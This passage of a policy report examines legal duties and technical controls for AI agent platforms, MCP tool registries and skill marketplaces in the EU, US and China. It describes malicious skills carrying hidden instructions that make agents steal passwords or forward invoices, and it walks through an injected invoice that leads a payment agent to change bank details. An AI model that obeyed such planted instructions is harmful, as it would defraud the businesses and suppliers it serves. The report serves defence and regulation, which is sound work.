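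An extension that steals passwords would almost certainly count as illegal content. One that deletes files by accident might not break any law, in which case a report would not oblige the marketplace to act.

The Act's identity checks may not cover everyone who publishes a skill. A marketplace that lets consumers make contracts with traders must collect each trader's name, contact details, payment account and identification, and make reasonable efforts to check them. A trader is someone acting for business purposes. The author of a free skill may not be a trader, and downloading the skill may involve no purchase, so an anonymous author could publish it without any identity check. Bouzoukas's proposal to verify every publisher would therefore add checks even in the EU.

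Product law may also not cover some extensions. The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as something made of computer code, so a skill that consists only of instructions in ordinary English may not qualify, even though an agent following it can do the same damage as a program. Such a skill may also fall outside the Product Liability Directive, whose introductory text excludes mere information from what counts as a product. Courts could decide that instructions written to control an agent are more than information, but neither law settles whether these skills are covered.

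If an extension does contain code, what the law requires depends on whether the extension is supplied commercially. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a business that sells the extension is its manufacturer, and a marketplace that supplies it commercially can be a distributor. From December 2027, a distributor must check for the required safety marking and documents and stop supplying products it has reason to believe break the rules. According to the Act's introductory text, merely hosting software in an open repository does not make someone a distributor. The Product Liability Directive likewise excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds such software into its own product can still be liable for harm the product causes.

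Under the directive, a consumer marketplace can be liable in place of a missing manufacturer if it presented the product so that an average consumer would think the marketplace supplied it. It can avoid liability by promptly identifying a responsible company in the EU. A marketplace that clearly labels independent authors is therefore much less likely to be liable than one that sells extensions under its own brand.

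The AI Act adds little for most marketplaces. Distributors of high-risk AI systems will have to check the systems' paperwork, but an extension is usually only part of an AI system.

### Is a tool registry a hosting service?

The official MCP Registry stores short files describing servers at their publishers' request, which fits the Digital Services Act's definition of hosting. On that reading, the registry must accept reports about its entries. If an entry impersonates a bank, the maintainers could satisfy the Act by removing it, even though the fake server would stay online elsewhere.

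There are two reasons to doubt that a tool registry is a hosting service under the Act. First, a registry mainly helps people find something that another company stores, and the Act's introductory text lists domain-name registries as examples of services that merely transmit information, which have no duty to run a reporting system. But a tool registry keeps and publishes the descriptions that its users write, so the hosting label seems to fit it better. Second, EU law requires a service to be "normally provided for remuneration", and a free community project may not meet that test. However, the Commission designated Wikipedia as a very large platform under the Act in 2023, which suggests that the Act can apply to a service that is free to users and run by a nonprofit.

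Product law hardly applies to a bare registry, because the registry supplies no product. But the Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on open-source stewards. A steward is an organisation, other than the manufacturer, that gives sustained support to particular open-source software meant for commercial use. It must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with authorities and report some vulnerabilities and incidents, but it can't be fined.

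The Linux Foundation, whose Agentic AI Foundation took over MCP in December 2025, could be a steward for the software kits that programmers use to connect agents to tools, but an informal working group with no legal personality could not. A steward's duties concern the software it supports, and would not require anyone to check whether the servers listed in a registry are safe.

### Existing American law and Section 230

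The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent*, by the law firm Dickinson Wright (2026), describes how older rules apply. Under the law of agency, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it, and in nearly every state an order placed by software can bind a business even if no person reviewed it. If the plumbing firm's agent orders 500 taps, the firm is probably responsible for the order.

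Existing law is harder to apply to hacking by agents. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, generally requires someone to have acted intentionally or knowingly, and a company may not know that its agent is breaking into anything. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes law professor Gabriel Weil, who warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and nobody would be liable.

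Victims can also sue for negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and thereby caused their injury. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that specialists at a Washington event thought liability would be harder to establish when several parties had modified an open-source model. A platform that executes the agent's actions is easier to connect to the harm than a registry that once listed a tool.

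Courts have some precedent for holding the vendor responsible as well as its customer. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant argued that a supplier of AI hiring software was the employer's agent and could be liable for discrimination, and a federal court in California let the claim proceed. Contracts often shift responsibility to the customer. Dickinson Wright found that one large AI provider's commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can limit what the plumbing firm recovers from its supplier, but they don't bind outsiders whom the agent harms.

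Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, with which Congress overrode the *Prodigy* decision, gives intermediaries their broadest protection. It prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and it separately protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. A marketplace can therefore screen extensions without becoming responsible for all of them. Marketplaces also have no general federal duty, comparable to the EU's, to set up a system for reporting illegal content.

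Courts have not agreed on how far Section 230 protects someone who distributes harmful code. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users lost money after downloading a fake cryptocurrency wallet from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 blocked claims over Apple's decision to offer the app, but not claims about Apple's own statements on the store's safety. A skill marketplace could use the same argument. But in *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from a product liability claim over an exploding laptop battery that another company sold through its site. The claim depended on Amazon's role in the sale, so a marketplace that takes payment for extensions might face a similar one.

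Section 230 covers information from "another" provider, so a bare registry, which publishes descriptions that others wrote, has the strongest case for protection. A hosted platform has the weakest case because its own software helps produce the agent's output and then carries out its tool calls. The platform could argue that the customer and the model developer created the harmful instruction, but that argument is weaker when the claim concerns the platform's own design, such as a missing limit on payments.

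### Bills on hacking and product liability

Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, describes a debate over whether to hold AI companies liable under the existing hacking statute, Federal Trade Commission rules or new law. Four recent bills would bind different parties.

| Bill | Who would carry the liability or duty | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | AI companies, under product liability law | Introduced in September 2025 |
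| CLAIM Act | AI developers | Draft released in October 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents | Announced on 1 October 2026; not law by 9 November |
| AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) | Agent providers and very large online services | Introduced on 21 July 2026; in a Senate committee |

Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

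The first two proposals adapt product liability. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) describes the AI LEAD Act as classifying AI systems as products, so that people could sue when one harms them. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, the act would hold developers responsible even if they took reasonable care. A platform that sells its own agents might count as a developer under such a law, but a company that only lists tools would be a poor fit.

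Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the hacking statute to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop either group. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, while MeriTalk's article and Dickinson Wright describe it as announced.

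Whether the bill would bind agent platforms depends on the word "operator". The bookkeeper decides what her agent should do, but the platform's servers run it, so either could be the operator. Hawley's outline suggests it is the customer. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, he distinguishes companies that design agents recklessly from users who deploy them recklessly. A platform that built the agent could be a developer, while one that only rents out the software could argue that it is neither a developer nor a user. Marketplaces and registries do not appear in either account.

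The bill also differs from a gatekeeper duty because it would make an operator liable only after damage occurred, and only if the operator acted with the required knowledge and recklessness. It would not require anyone to verify extension authors, report suspicious customers or keep a stop switch. Fear of prosecution could lead companies to do some of these things anyway, but it could also discourage platforms from looking closely at what their customers' agents can do.

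### Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill comes closer to regulating intermediaries, but its terms are confusing. It defines a "large online platform" as a consumer service, such as a shop, social network or bank, with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. This is usually a service that agents visit, which makes it a tool provider. The bill calls a company that builds or runs agents a "custodial user agent provider". AI services can also be large online platforms, so the company behind a very popular chatbot could be both.

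The *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a draft that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner published in June, would give each user of a large online service the right to appoint an agent. The service would have to admit the agent through an interface, on fair terms and with the same access as the user. The agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using that interface. The Commission could let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or an approved certifier would evaluate each registration within 180 days.

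Registered agents would have a duty to protect the user's data, avoid foreseeable harm to the user, act with ordinary care and keep real-time records that the user could see. They could not pass their authority to another company's AI without the user's specific permission, and the recipient would then have the same duties. Users could not waive these protections. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to ensure its agents followed the rules, and the Commission could remove the provider from the register for violations. When setting a fine, the Commission would count each affected user as a separate violation.

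A hosted agent platform would probably have to register if its agents use these interfaces, since the draft covers anyone who "operates or offers" such an agent. It also covers people who run an agent for themselves. If the bookkeeper's nephew installed OpenClaw on the office computer and connected it to a large email service through such an interface, the plumbing firm would become a provider and have to register. The bill could therefore reach self-hosted agents without regulating the people who publish the software. Chan and colleagues' proposal to have tool providers refuse agents without identification would work in much the same way.

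The bill would let a large online service turn away an agent whose provider had not registered, or one that repeatedly aided fraud. The service could also set necessary security standards. But if it refused an agent under those standards, it would have to explain why, report the refusal to the Commission and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The service could keep the agent locked out during that time, and the provider could appeal. These limits are meant partly to stop a large company from using security as an excuse to exclude its competitors' agents.

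Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, says the version introduced in July has the same main components as the draft, and finds two large omissions. The bill doesn't address agents that control the user's browser and visit a site as if they were the user, so an agent might avoid the official interface. It also doesn't specify who pays when a properly registered agent does something its user never authorised. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* said of the draft that the necessary privacy and security arrangements did not yet exist.

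The draft bill places no duties on tool registries or extension marketplaces. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* describes a Federal Trade Commission "registry", but it would list trusted agents, not tools. A malicious extension could reach a registered agent through an unregistered marketplace, and the bill would hold the agent's provider responsible for failing to guard against it.

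### Chinese duties on AI services and app stores

China has two rules that come closer to gatekeeper duties, although neither names agent platforms. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to companies that offer such services to the public in China, including through programming interfaces, and could well cover agent platforms. A provider that discovers a user breaking the law with its service must act, for example by limiting or ending the user's access. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

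The other rule has required app stores since September 2025 to ask developers whether an app generates content with AI and, if so, to check the developer's materials on how it labels that content. A marketplace for agent extensions might qualify as an app store, but the check covers only labels on text, images and other media, so it would not reveal whether an extension contains instructions for an agent to steal a password.

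## Are platforms few, and do they see more than model developers?

There are fewer agent platforms than businesses that use agents, but there may be even fewer model developers. A platform company can usually record more of an agent's work than a model developer can, though it doesn't always keep the records.

### How many platforms there are

Staufer and colleagues began their index with 95 candidates, which they found mostly by using AI research tools. To be included, an agent had to attract a lot of public interest, or come from either a company worth at least $1 billion or a developer prominent in AI safety and transparency initiatives. It also had to be open to the public, usable without programming skills and suited to general tasks, which ruled out products that only write code or analyse legal documents. Thirty agents met these criteria as of the end of 2025.

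Thirteen of the 30 are enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. They include Microsoft Copilot Studio, Salesforce Agentforce, Zapier and n8n. The other 17 are chat applications and agents that operate a browser or a device.

Thirteen is a minimum, because the selection favours well-known products. Staufer and colleagues also usually combined a company's ready-made agents and its agent builder into one entry if the two had similar uses. They mention a website that listed more than 600 agentic products in 2025. It's unclear how many of those host agents for other people, but the real number of platforms could be in the hundreds.

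Deployers far outnumber platforms. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A single platform can also have many agents. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* reports over 36,000 in Agentverse's public registry by early 2026, although some may be inactive and one developer can register many.

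The model layer looks more concentrated. Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main exceptions are agents from Chinese developers that run their own models. A rule that bound these three developers would reach most of the index, including chat and browser agents that a duty on enterprise platforms would miss. If the only goal were to regulate as few companies as possible, regulators should start with the model developers.

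That comparison has two limitations. First, nine of the 30 agents let users choose between models from different suppliers, so a business could switch to a less common model and stay on the same platform. Second, the index covers prominent products, and agents outside it may use a wider range of models, including ones that people download and run themselves.

The index is more encouraging about whether a regulator could find someone to impose duties on. Twenty-three of the 30 products are fully closed, so nobody outside the company can inspect or copy the software that runs the agent. The other seven, including OpenAI Codex, Google Gemini CLI and n8n, publish their framework or the program around the model. Anyone can run a modified copy of that code, and a duty on the original company would not necessarily apply to the copy.

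### How many tools and registries there are

Twenty of the 30 agents support MCP, so counts of MCP servers are the best available guide to the number of tools. These counts vary greatly depending on what researchers include.

Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, collected listings from 17 websites that they call marketplaces, though most are closer to tool registries. The sites had 368,754 listings that led to usable public code. Removing duplicates left 124,267 distinct projects, so each project appeared about three times on average. The researchers extracted 1.33 million tools from the code.

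One Chinese site, mcpmarket.cn, has 37% of the listings, and the largest three sites have 64%. The six Chinese sites together have 56%, so an EU or American duty on registries might not reach most listings. Some of the smaller sites belong to individuals. A man in Sweden runs one with almost 18,000 listings and could struggle to check them all.

Registries copy from one another, but they don't all hold the same servers. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) used an earlier collection of over 10,000 servers and found only 862 that appeared on all three of MCP.so, Pulse and Glama. Another 3,494 appeared on MCP.so but not on the other two. Removing a malicious entry from one registry would leave copies on others, and a regulator that watched only one registry would miss many servers.

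Many listed servers don't work. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers and tried to run 400 chosen at random from those that users install from npm. Only 48.8% completed the first exchange of messages that MCP requires, and 37.5% never started. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) found a higher success rate among 7,222 local open-source servers from nine registries. Of the servers written in Python, 86.3% started, as did 72.7% of those written for Node, the other common environment. However, the researchers had already excluded archived projects and unavailable code, which would raise the success rate.

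Counts of servers running on the internet vary even more. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses in May 2026 from Censys, a company that scans the internet. The researchers confirmed about 640 active servers in July and treated that as a conservative minimum. All of these totals exclude the unpublished functions that businesses write for their own agents, which receive most of the tool calls made by Anthropic's models.

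Many tools can also depend on a few services. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools, written by different programmers, that send email through Gmail. Across the study, 98.5% of tools had at least one comparable alternative, and 74.1% had at least 20. A regulator that removed one Gmail tool would achieve little, because an agent could use another, but all 18 need Google to deliver the message. For this kind of tool, the company that operates the underlying service is a narrower chokepoint than any registry.

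### How use is distributed

Listing a tool doesn't show that anyone uses it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, collected 177,436 tools and used downloads as a rough measure of their popularity. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Tools that change something, such as by sending an email or editing a file, grew from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

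Tang and colleagues, by contrast, put 85% of tools outside software development. Most of the gap is probably because the two studies categorize tools differently. Stein matched tools to occupations, so managing a server counts as computing work, while Tang and colleagues have separate categories for infrastructure, data and the web. Their collection of tools is also much larger and more recent.

Stein had download figures for only 3,854 servers. Downloads don't show whether an agent ever called the tool, and they don't cover servers that people reach over the internet without installing anything.

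A small study suggests that hosting for those remote servers may be concentrated. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, tried to contact 179 servers and reached 76, of which 65 were on Cloudflare's network. Sohail measured concentration by summing the squares of the networks' shares, so that a monopoly scores 1. The result was 0.736, far above the study's threshold of 0.25 for a highly concentrated market.

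The sample exaggerates the result because Sohail took 150 of the 179 addresses from Smithery, a company that both lists and hosts servers. All 56 Smithery servers that responded shared one domain. If all 56 use Cloudflare, only 9 of the 20 servers reached through the official MCP Registry use it. The score for those 20 alone would be about 0.28, barely over the threshold. The data is also dated June 2025, which is old for such a fast-growing field.

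None of these studies measures market share, such as the fraction of the world's agents, customers or tool calls each platform has, or the share of installations that begin at each registry. Without such figures, nobody can estimate s, the share of harmful activity that passes through covered platforms. The number of platforms alone doesn't show how many companies a regulator would have to supervise. If three platforms ran 80% of business agents, a regulator could cover most agents by binding three companies, but if those three ran only 20%, it might need to supervise hundreds of companies to get the same coverage.

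### What each party can record

The table uses the plumbing firm's invoice agent to show what each party can normally record in the course of its work, whether or not it keeps the record. The row for the framework author applies if the firm runs the agent on its own computer.

| Party | What it can record | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The instructions, the extension's text, the invoice, the tool calls the model requests and the results sent back to it | The firm's identity, what happened outside the conversation, and work done by other developers' models |
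| Hosted platform | The customer's identity, the credentials or access permissions, every tool call it executes, the results, and activity across several models | What happens inside the email and storage services, and work on other platforms |
| Framework author | Nothing, unless the software sends usage reports | The agent's work on the user's machine |
| Registry | The storage server's listing, the publisher's account and changes to the entry | Which agents use the server and what they do |
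| Marketplace | The extension's text and versions, the author's account and downloads | What the agent does after installation |
| Tool provider | The firm's account, and the time, content and outcome of each request to its own service | The reason for the request and calls to other services |
| Deployer | Its own instructions, its mailbox and files, and any history the platform provides | Activity at other businesses and the workings of the model |

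Suppose the freelancer's extension contains a hidden instruction to forward every invoice to a stranger. The model developer receives both the instruction and the model's tool call to forward the message, which is enough to recognise the attack. The platform company has the same text and also knows which customer is at risk, which mailbox the agent used and whether the email company accepted the message. It can look for other customers who installed the extension, whichever model they use.

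A model developer can compare activity across platforms. If the same extension is popular on ten platforms, the developer may receive its text from all ten, while each platform company sees only its own customers. The developer may therefore see more of an attack that spreads across platforms, although a platform company usually sees more about one agent.

### What a model developer can see in practice

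Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes these limits from the developer's side. The company analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public programming interface, and sessions in its own coding product, Claude Code. The interface data covered agents at thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably group separate requests into sessions, so it analysed each of these calls in isolation.

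Anthropic also couldn't always tell whether an action was real. Some agents ordered financial trades, but Anthropic couldn't check whether anyone executed them. It believed that many apparent attempts to steal data were tests. An agent that seemed to act alone might also have had a person checking its work later, in software that Anthropic couldn't see. But in Claude Code, which Anthropic runs itself, it could follow a task from start to finish.

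This supports the case for looking at platforms, but some of the limits on what model developers see could be reduced. An application normally sends the conversation so far with each request, so the last of the invoice agent's three requests contains almost all of the morning's work. Linking requests is harder when an agent runs for hours, discards old messages or divides a job among several conversations. Even then, a law or contract could require customers to attach the same session number to every request in a job. That might cost less than new platform duties, although it wouldn't show whether an action succeeded.

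The comparison between platforms and model developers also stops being useful when one company is both. Staufer and colleagues found that OpenAI controls both the model and the surrounding software of ChatGPT Agent and can see how people use it. A duty on OpenAI as a platform would cover much the same information as a duty on it as a model developer.

### Why control is fragmented

Most companies in the index control only part of an agent. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot, a business software company whose Breeze platform lets customers build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot runs the software that coordinates the agent, OpenAI supplies the models, and the customer decides what the agent should do and which events start it, such as a change in a sales record.

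By default, agents that customers create in HubSpot's Breeze need a person to approve their actions, but agents that start automatically can work without approval. HubSpot can't anticipate every use its customers will find, and its licence terms may limit what it can see of the finished agent. Customers can't inspect how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither side fully controls or sees what the other contributes.

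This weakens the idea that a platform company has complete information. HubSpot could record that an agent changed 500 customer records in an hour, but it might not know whether the customer wanted that. It could ask, or the customer could set limits in advance. If a duty relied on HubSpot to recognise mistakes, the customer would have to supply some of this information.

A registry is in a much weaker position. Sohail distinguishes between what an outsider can learn by reading a listing, by connecting to the server, and by examining its tools. A listing typically gives a description, some categories and a few technical details. The names and descriptions of the tools come from the server, and 63 of the 76 servers that Sohail reached required a login to see them. The login protects the service from strangers, but it also stops automated scanners from checking whether a tool's description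 contains hidden instructions to an agent. A scanner found no such instructions on the seven open servers, which are too few to draw conclusions about the rest.

Registries could get more information without watching anyone's agent. Sohail suggests that operators publish signed records of each version of their tools, so that others can check for changes without logging in. Public code is another source. Stein notes that an unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI offered their own connections to the service. Stein also tracked tools that let agents make transactions, as part of a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A regulator can use such monitoring to learn that agents are gaining a new ability, but not to identify the agent that misused one.

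### What platforms keep

A platform company's position matters to an investigator only if the company keeps the right records. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (Azarang, 2026) surveyed the documentation of 27 platforms that serve models or agents, including Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, OpenAI and Anthropic. It graded each type of record as default if the platform creates it whenever a customer uses the relevant function, optional if the customer has to turn on something extra, or absent. The survey did a second round of grading without access to the first round's results and stored a digital fingerprint of every page it consulted.

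Suppose the invoice agent starts to pay bills and sends money to the wrong supplier. An investigator would want to know exactly which model, instructions and tools the agent had at the time. A version number helps, but a fingerprint calculated from the contents is better, because any change to them produces a different fingerprint.

| Record | Default | Optional | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model or software in use | 7 | 2 | 18 |
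| Who approved the agent or model for use, and when | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Where the model or agent came from | 11 | 3 | 13 |
| Numbered or named version of the agent's setup | 16 | 2 | 9 |
| Fingerprint of the agent's setup | 0 | 2 | 25 |

By default, 16 of the 27 platforms keep numbered or named versions of most or all of an agent's setup, and none creates a fingerprint of the setup. A version can be misleading if something it depends on changes. On Vertex AI, a saved version can point to files in storage instead of containing them. On Vercel, a customer's routing rules can change which model answers without creating a new version of the agent.

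Approval records are also incomplete. Azarang found platforms that record who asked to deploy an agent but not who approved it. One platform had a detailed log of these events, but it was off by default, and customers could not recover records from before they turned it on.

The survey is useful but limited evidence. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it graded platforms on what their manuals describe, so a platform may keep more records than its manual mentions. The two rounds of grading initially agreed on 78 of the 108 main grades, though they agreed on 23 of 27 for the fingerprint of the setup, the most striking result. The 27 platforms also differ from the enterprise platforms in the index. They include Ollama, which people can run on their own computers, and leave out HubSpot, Salesforce and Zapier. Most importantly, Azarang looked at records of what a customer put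 into use, so the survey doesn't show how many platforms keep a log of every tool call.

There is little other evidence on those logs. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* found that Agentverse keeps only recent logs for its hosted agents and gives developers no way to search them. Ten of the 30 agents in the index show users a detailed trace of their actions, while 12 offer no usage monitoring or only a notice when the user reaches a limit. Staufer and colleagues couldn't tell from public information whether customers of many enterprise agents can monitor individual runs. The companies may hold internal logs that customers never see.

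These practices can also change quickly. According to Azarang, OpenAI planned to close its agent builder on 30 November 2026 and leave customers to keep agent versions in their own code repositories, while Anthropic was introducing stored versions of the agents it hosts. A company could therefore gain or lose useful records through an ordinary product decision, and a legal duty to keep them would prevent the loss.

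### Contracts, privacy law and divided tasks

Some customers don't want their suppliers to keep records. A law firm that uses an agent to sort client letters might insist on a contract that requires the platform company and the model developer to delete everything once each request is complete. If the firm discovered a leak six months later, neither company would have a record of the agent's actions unless the contract allowed a limited log.

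Chan and colleagues note that a company may also choose not to store what passes through its system, to respect users' privacy. Even Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the data behind their study because of privacy restrictions, so they had Claude classify the tool calls and checked its answers against internal data where they could.

Privacy law also restricts platform companies. The invoices that reach the plumbing firm may contain the names, addresses and bank details of self-employed suppliers. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a platform company that handles this information on the firm's behalf must generally follow the firm's instructions, and nobody may keep personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The platform company therefore couldn't store every invoice just in case an investigator later needed it.

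The regulation makes an exception where EU or national law requires a company to process the data. A legal duty on platforms could therefore authorize them to keep certain records, if the law defined those records narrowly enough. A log of the time, tool and outcome of each call would reveal much less than a copy of every email, but it would be less useful for finding a hidden instruction, because the instruction would be in the email's text.

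Contracts and privacy law restrict both model developers and platform companies, so they reduce what either could give a regulator but don't reverse the comparison between the two. The deployer is freer to keep its own records, but a small business may not know which ones it needs.

Finally, one job can pass through several platforms. Six agents in the index, all enterprise platforms, support Agent-to-Agent, a standard that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. An agent may also create other agents to do parts of a job, and Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that there was no method for detecting this.

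Suppose the plumbing firm's invoice agent runs on one platform and sends approved bills to a payment agent on another. A thief hides an instruction in an invoice to change the supplier's bank details. The first platform company sees the invoice but not the payment, the second sees a normal-looking payment request, and the bank sees a customer paying a bill. If both agents use the same model, its developer receives both the invoice and the payment request but may have no way to connect them. Only the plumbing firm has accounts on both platforms, and it would have to notice the theft and ask each company for its records.

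## What can a platform or registry stop?

A log may help the plumbing firm trace a theft, but an intermediary can prevent one only if it has some control over the tool or the agent. The table lists eight controls in the order they act, from before anyone can find a tool to after it has done harm. An "installed copy" is a tool or extension that a user has already added to an agent.

| Control | Who can apply it | Effect on installed copies |
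|---|---|---|
| Check who publishes the tool | Marketplace, registry | None |
| Review the tool before listing it | Marketplace, and a registry that fetches the code | None |
| Limit its permissions | Hosted platform, tool provider, deployer | Limits what they can do |
| Require human approval for risky actions | Hosted platform, tool provider, software on the user's machine | Holds up the action until someone agrees |
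| Slow or halt the agent | Hosted platform, tool provider, model developer | Stops or slows them |
| Revoke credentials | Tool provider, hosted platform, deployer | Cuts off their access to accounts |
| Remove the listing | Marketplace, registry | None |
| Notify the people who installed it | Marketplace, hosted platform | Depends on whether people act |

### Checking publishers and reviewing tools

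To publish in the official MCP Registry, a programmer must prove control of a GitHub account or a web domain, which then forms part of the server's name. Only the owner of example.com can publish under that domain, according to Model Context Protocol. This makes it harder to impersonate a bank, but it doesn't show who is behind a new account with an unfamiliar name.

In early 2026, an author needed only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old to publish a skill on ClawHub, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Investigators attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. No marketplace tied publication to a verified identity, so nobody could have told these accounts apart from those of honest newcomers. An identity check would at least make it harder for a banned author to come back under another name.

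It would not help when a thief takes over an honest author's account. SC Media's *MemTensor npm, PyPI packages compromised with cross-platform credential stealer* describes an attack in September 2026 on a plugin that gives OpenClaw a longer memory. Someone published three malicious versions from an account that had released legitimate ones.

The next defence is to review the tool itself. A marketplace can do this more easily than a registry because it holds the files. A registry would have to fetch the code from somewhere else, and if the tool runs on its author's own server, there may be no public code to fetch.

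Marketplaces also receive too many submissions for people to read. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* reports that OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they couldn't review all the new skills in time. Automated scanners therefore do most of the reviewing.

A single review also goes out of date. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had cloned existing skills and added malicious code later. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. A marketplace has to check every version of a skill to catch such changes.

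### Controlling an agent while it runs

A hosted platform can give the invoice agent permission to read the firm's mail but not to send any. The email company can help by offering separate permissions for reading and sending. A marketplace can only make authors declare which permissions their extensions need, and a declaration limits an extension only if the software running the agent enforces it.

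Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that nothing in OpenClaw separates a skill's authority from the agent's, so an installed skill can use every account and file the agent can reach.

Many skills also request more access than they need. In *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), Koc, Rivera and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA examined 67,453 skills that were public on ClawHub at the end of May. NVIDIA's SkillSpector scanner, which looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions, flagged 9,641 of them for this problem, its most common finding. ClawHub judged almost half of those 9,641 skills to be clean.

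Requiring human approval limits how an agent can use a broad permission. The platform could prepare a payment and wait for the bookkeeper to confirm it. The bank could also ask her to confirm, which would work even for an agent running on the office computer. ClawHub's rules, in OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, ban tools that spend money without clear human approval. The marketplace can refuse to list such tools, but the software on the user's machine still has to request the approval.

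It is difficult to decide when an agent should have to ask for approval. Chen and colleagues point out that a single mouse click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive operation, while a typed command may be easier to audit but carry more direct power. A rule that required approval for commands and never for clicks would miss some of the worst mistakes. It would probably be better to require approval based on an action's consequences, such as moving money out of an account or deleting a folder.

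The person also has to recognise that something is wrong. Koi (2026) reported that many of the first malicious ClawHub skills had professional-looking instructions telling users to install another program. A user who followed them had in effect approved the harmful step. Repeated prompts could make this worse if the bookkeeper gets used to clicking "yes".

If approval fails, a hosted platform can pause the agent between two tool calls because it runs the agent's loop. A model developer can suspend the customer's access to the model, and a tool provider can cap how many requests it accepts each minute. Such a cap might stop a faulty payment agent after three transfers instead of three hundred. It wouldn't reverse those three, which is why Chen and colleagues treat rollback, or undoing an action, as a separate control.

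If the firm runs both the agent and the model, the tool providers are usually the only intermediaries that can still slow or halt the agent. If the firm runs only the agent, the model developer usually can too.

### Removing a listing doesn't remove the copies

Removing a malicious skill from ClawHub protects people who would have installed it later, but not those who already have it. If the bookkeeper's nephew installs the skill on Monday and ClawHub takes it down on Wednesday, it is still on the plumbing firm's office computer on Thursday, and the agent still follows it.

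Deleting the skill might not be enough either. Unit 42 found that some of the early malware kept running after the user removed the skill that brought it in. Users had to clean up after the September attack themselves. SC Media reported that security researchers advised them to uninstall the plugin, stop the program it had started, delete leftover files and replace any passwords or keys it could have read.

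A hosted platform that stores its customers' extensions on its own servers can disable a bad extension for every customer at once, then search its logs, if it kept them, for accounts the extension used. Removing an extension can therefore have much more effect when the company that removes it also runs the agents.

Revoking credentials can cut off access for installed copies wherever they are. If the email company cancels the key that an agent uses to open a firm's mailbox, the key stops working for the agent and for any thief who has copied it. Halting the agent would not stop the thief. But the email company must first learn that someone has stolen the key, and it can only cancel keys to its own service.

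ClawHub can also revoke credentials, but only those authors use to publish. Revoking them stops a banned author from uploading more skills and does not affect the mailbox.

This leaves notifying users. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, the current rules for ClawHub, provides for hidden listings, bans and revoked publishing keys. It mentions emailing authors when a scanner finds their skills malicious, but it doesn't set out a way to notify the people who installed those skills or to remove their copies. OpenClaw has committed to publicly disclosing any ClawHub failure that lets malicious content reach users, but a public notice only helps people who read it. The duties Bouzoukas would impose include telling those affected.

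Koi offers a partial substitute, a free skill called Clawdex that compares a user's installed skills with Koi's list of malicious ones. Clawdex can find copies that ClawHub cannot reach, but only for users who know about it and trust another skill from the same marketplace.

### The MCP Registry leaves most moderation to others

Removing an entry achieves even less when a registry holds only descriptions. Under the MCP Registry's policy as of mid-2026, maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work, but they don't remove servers for being buggy, duplicating other servers, offering adult content or having security vulnerabilities.

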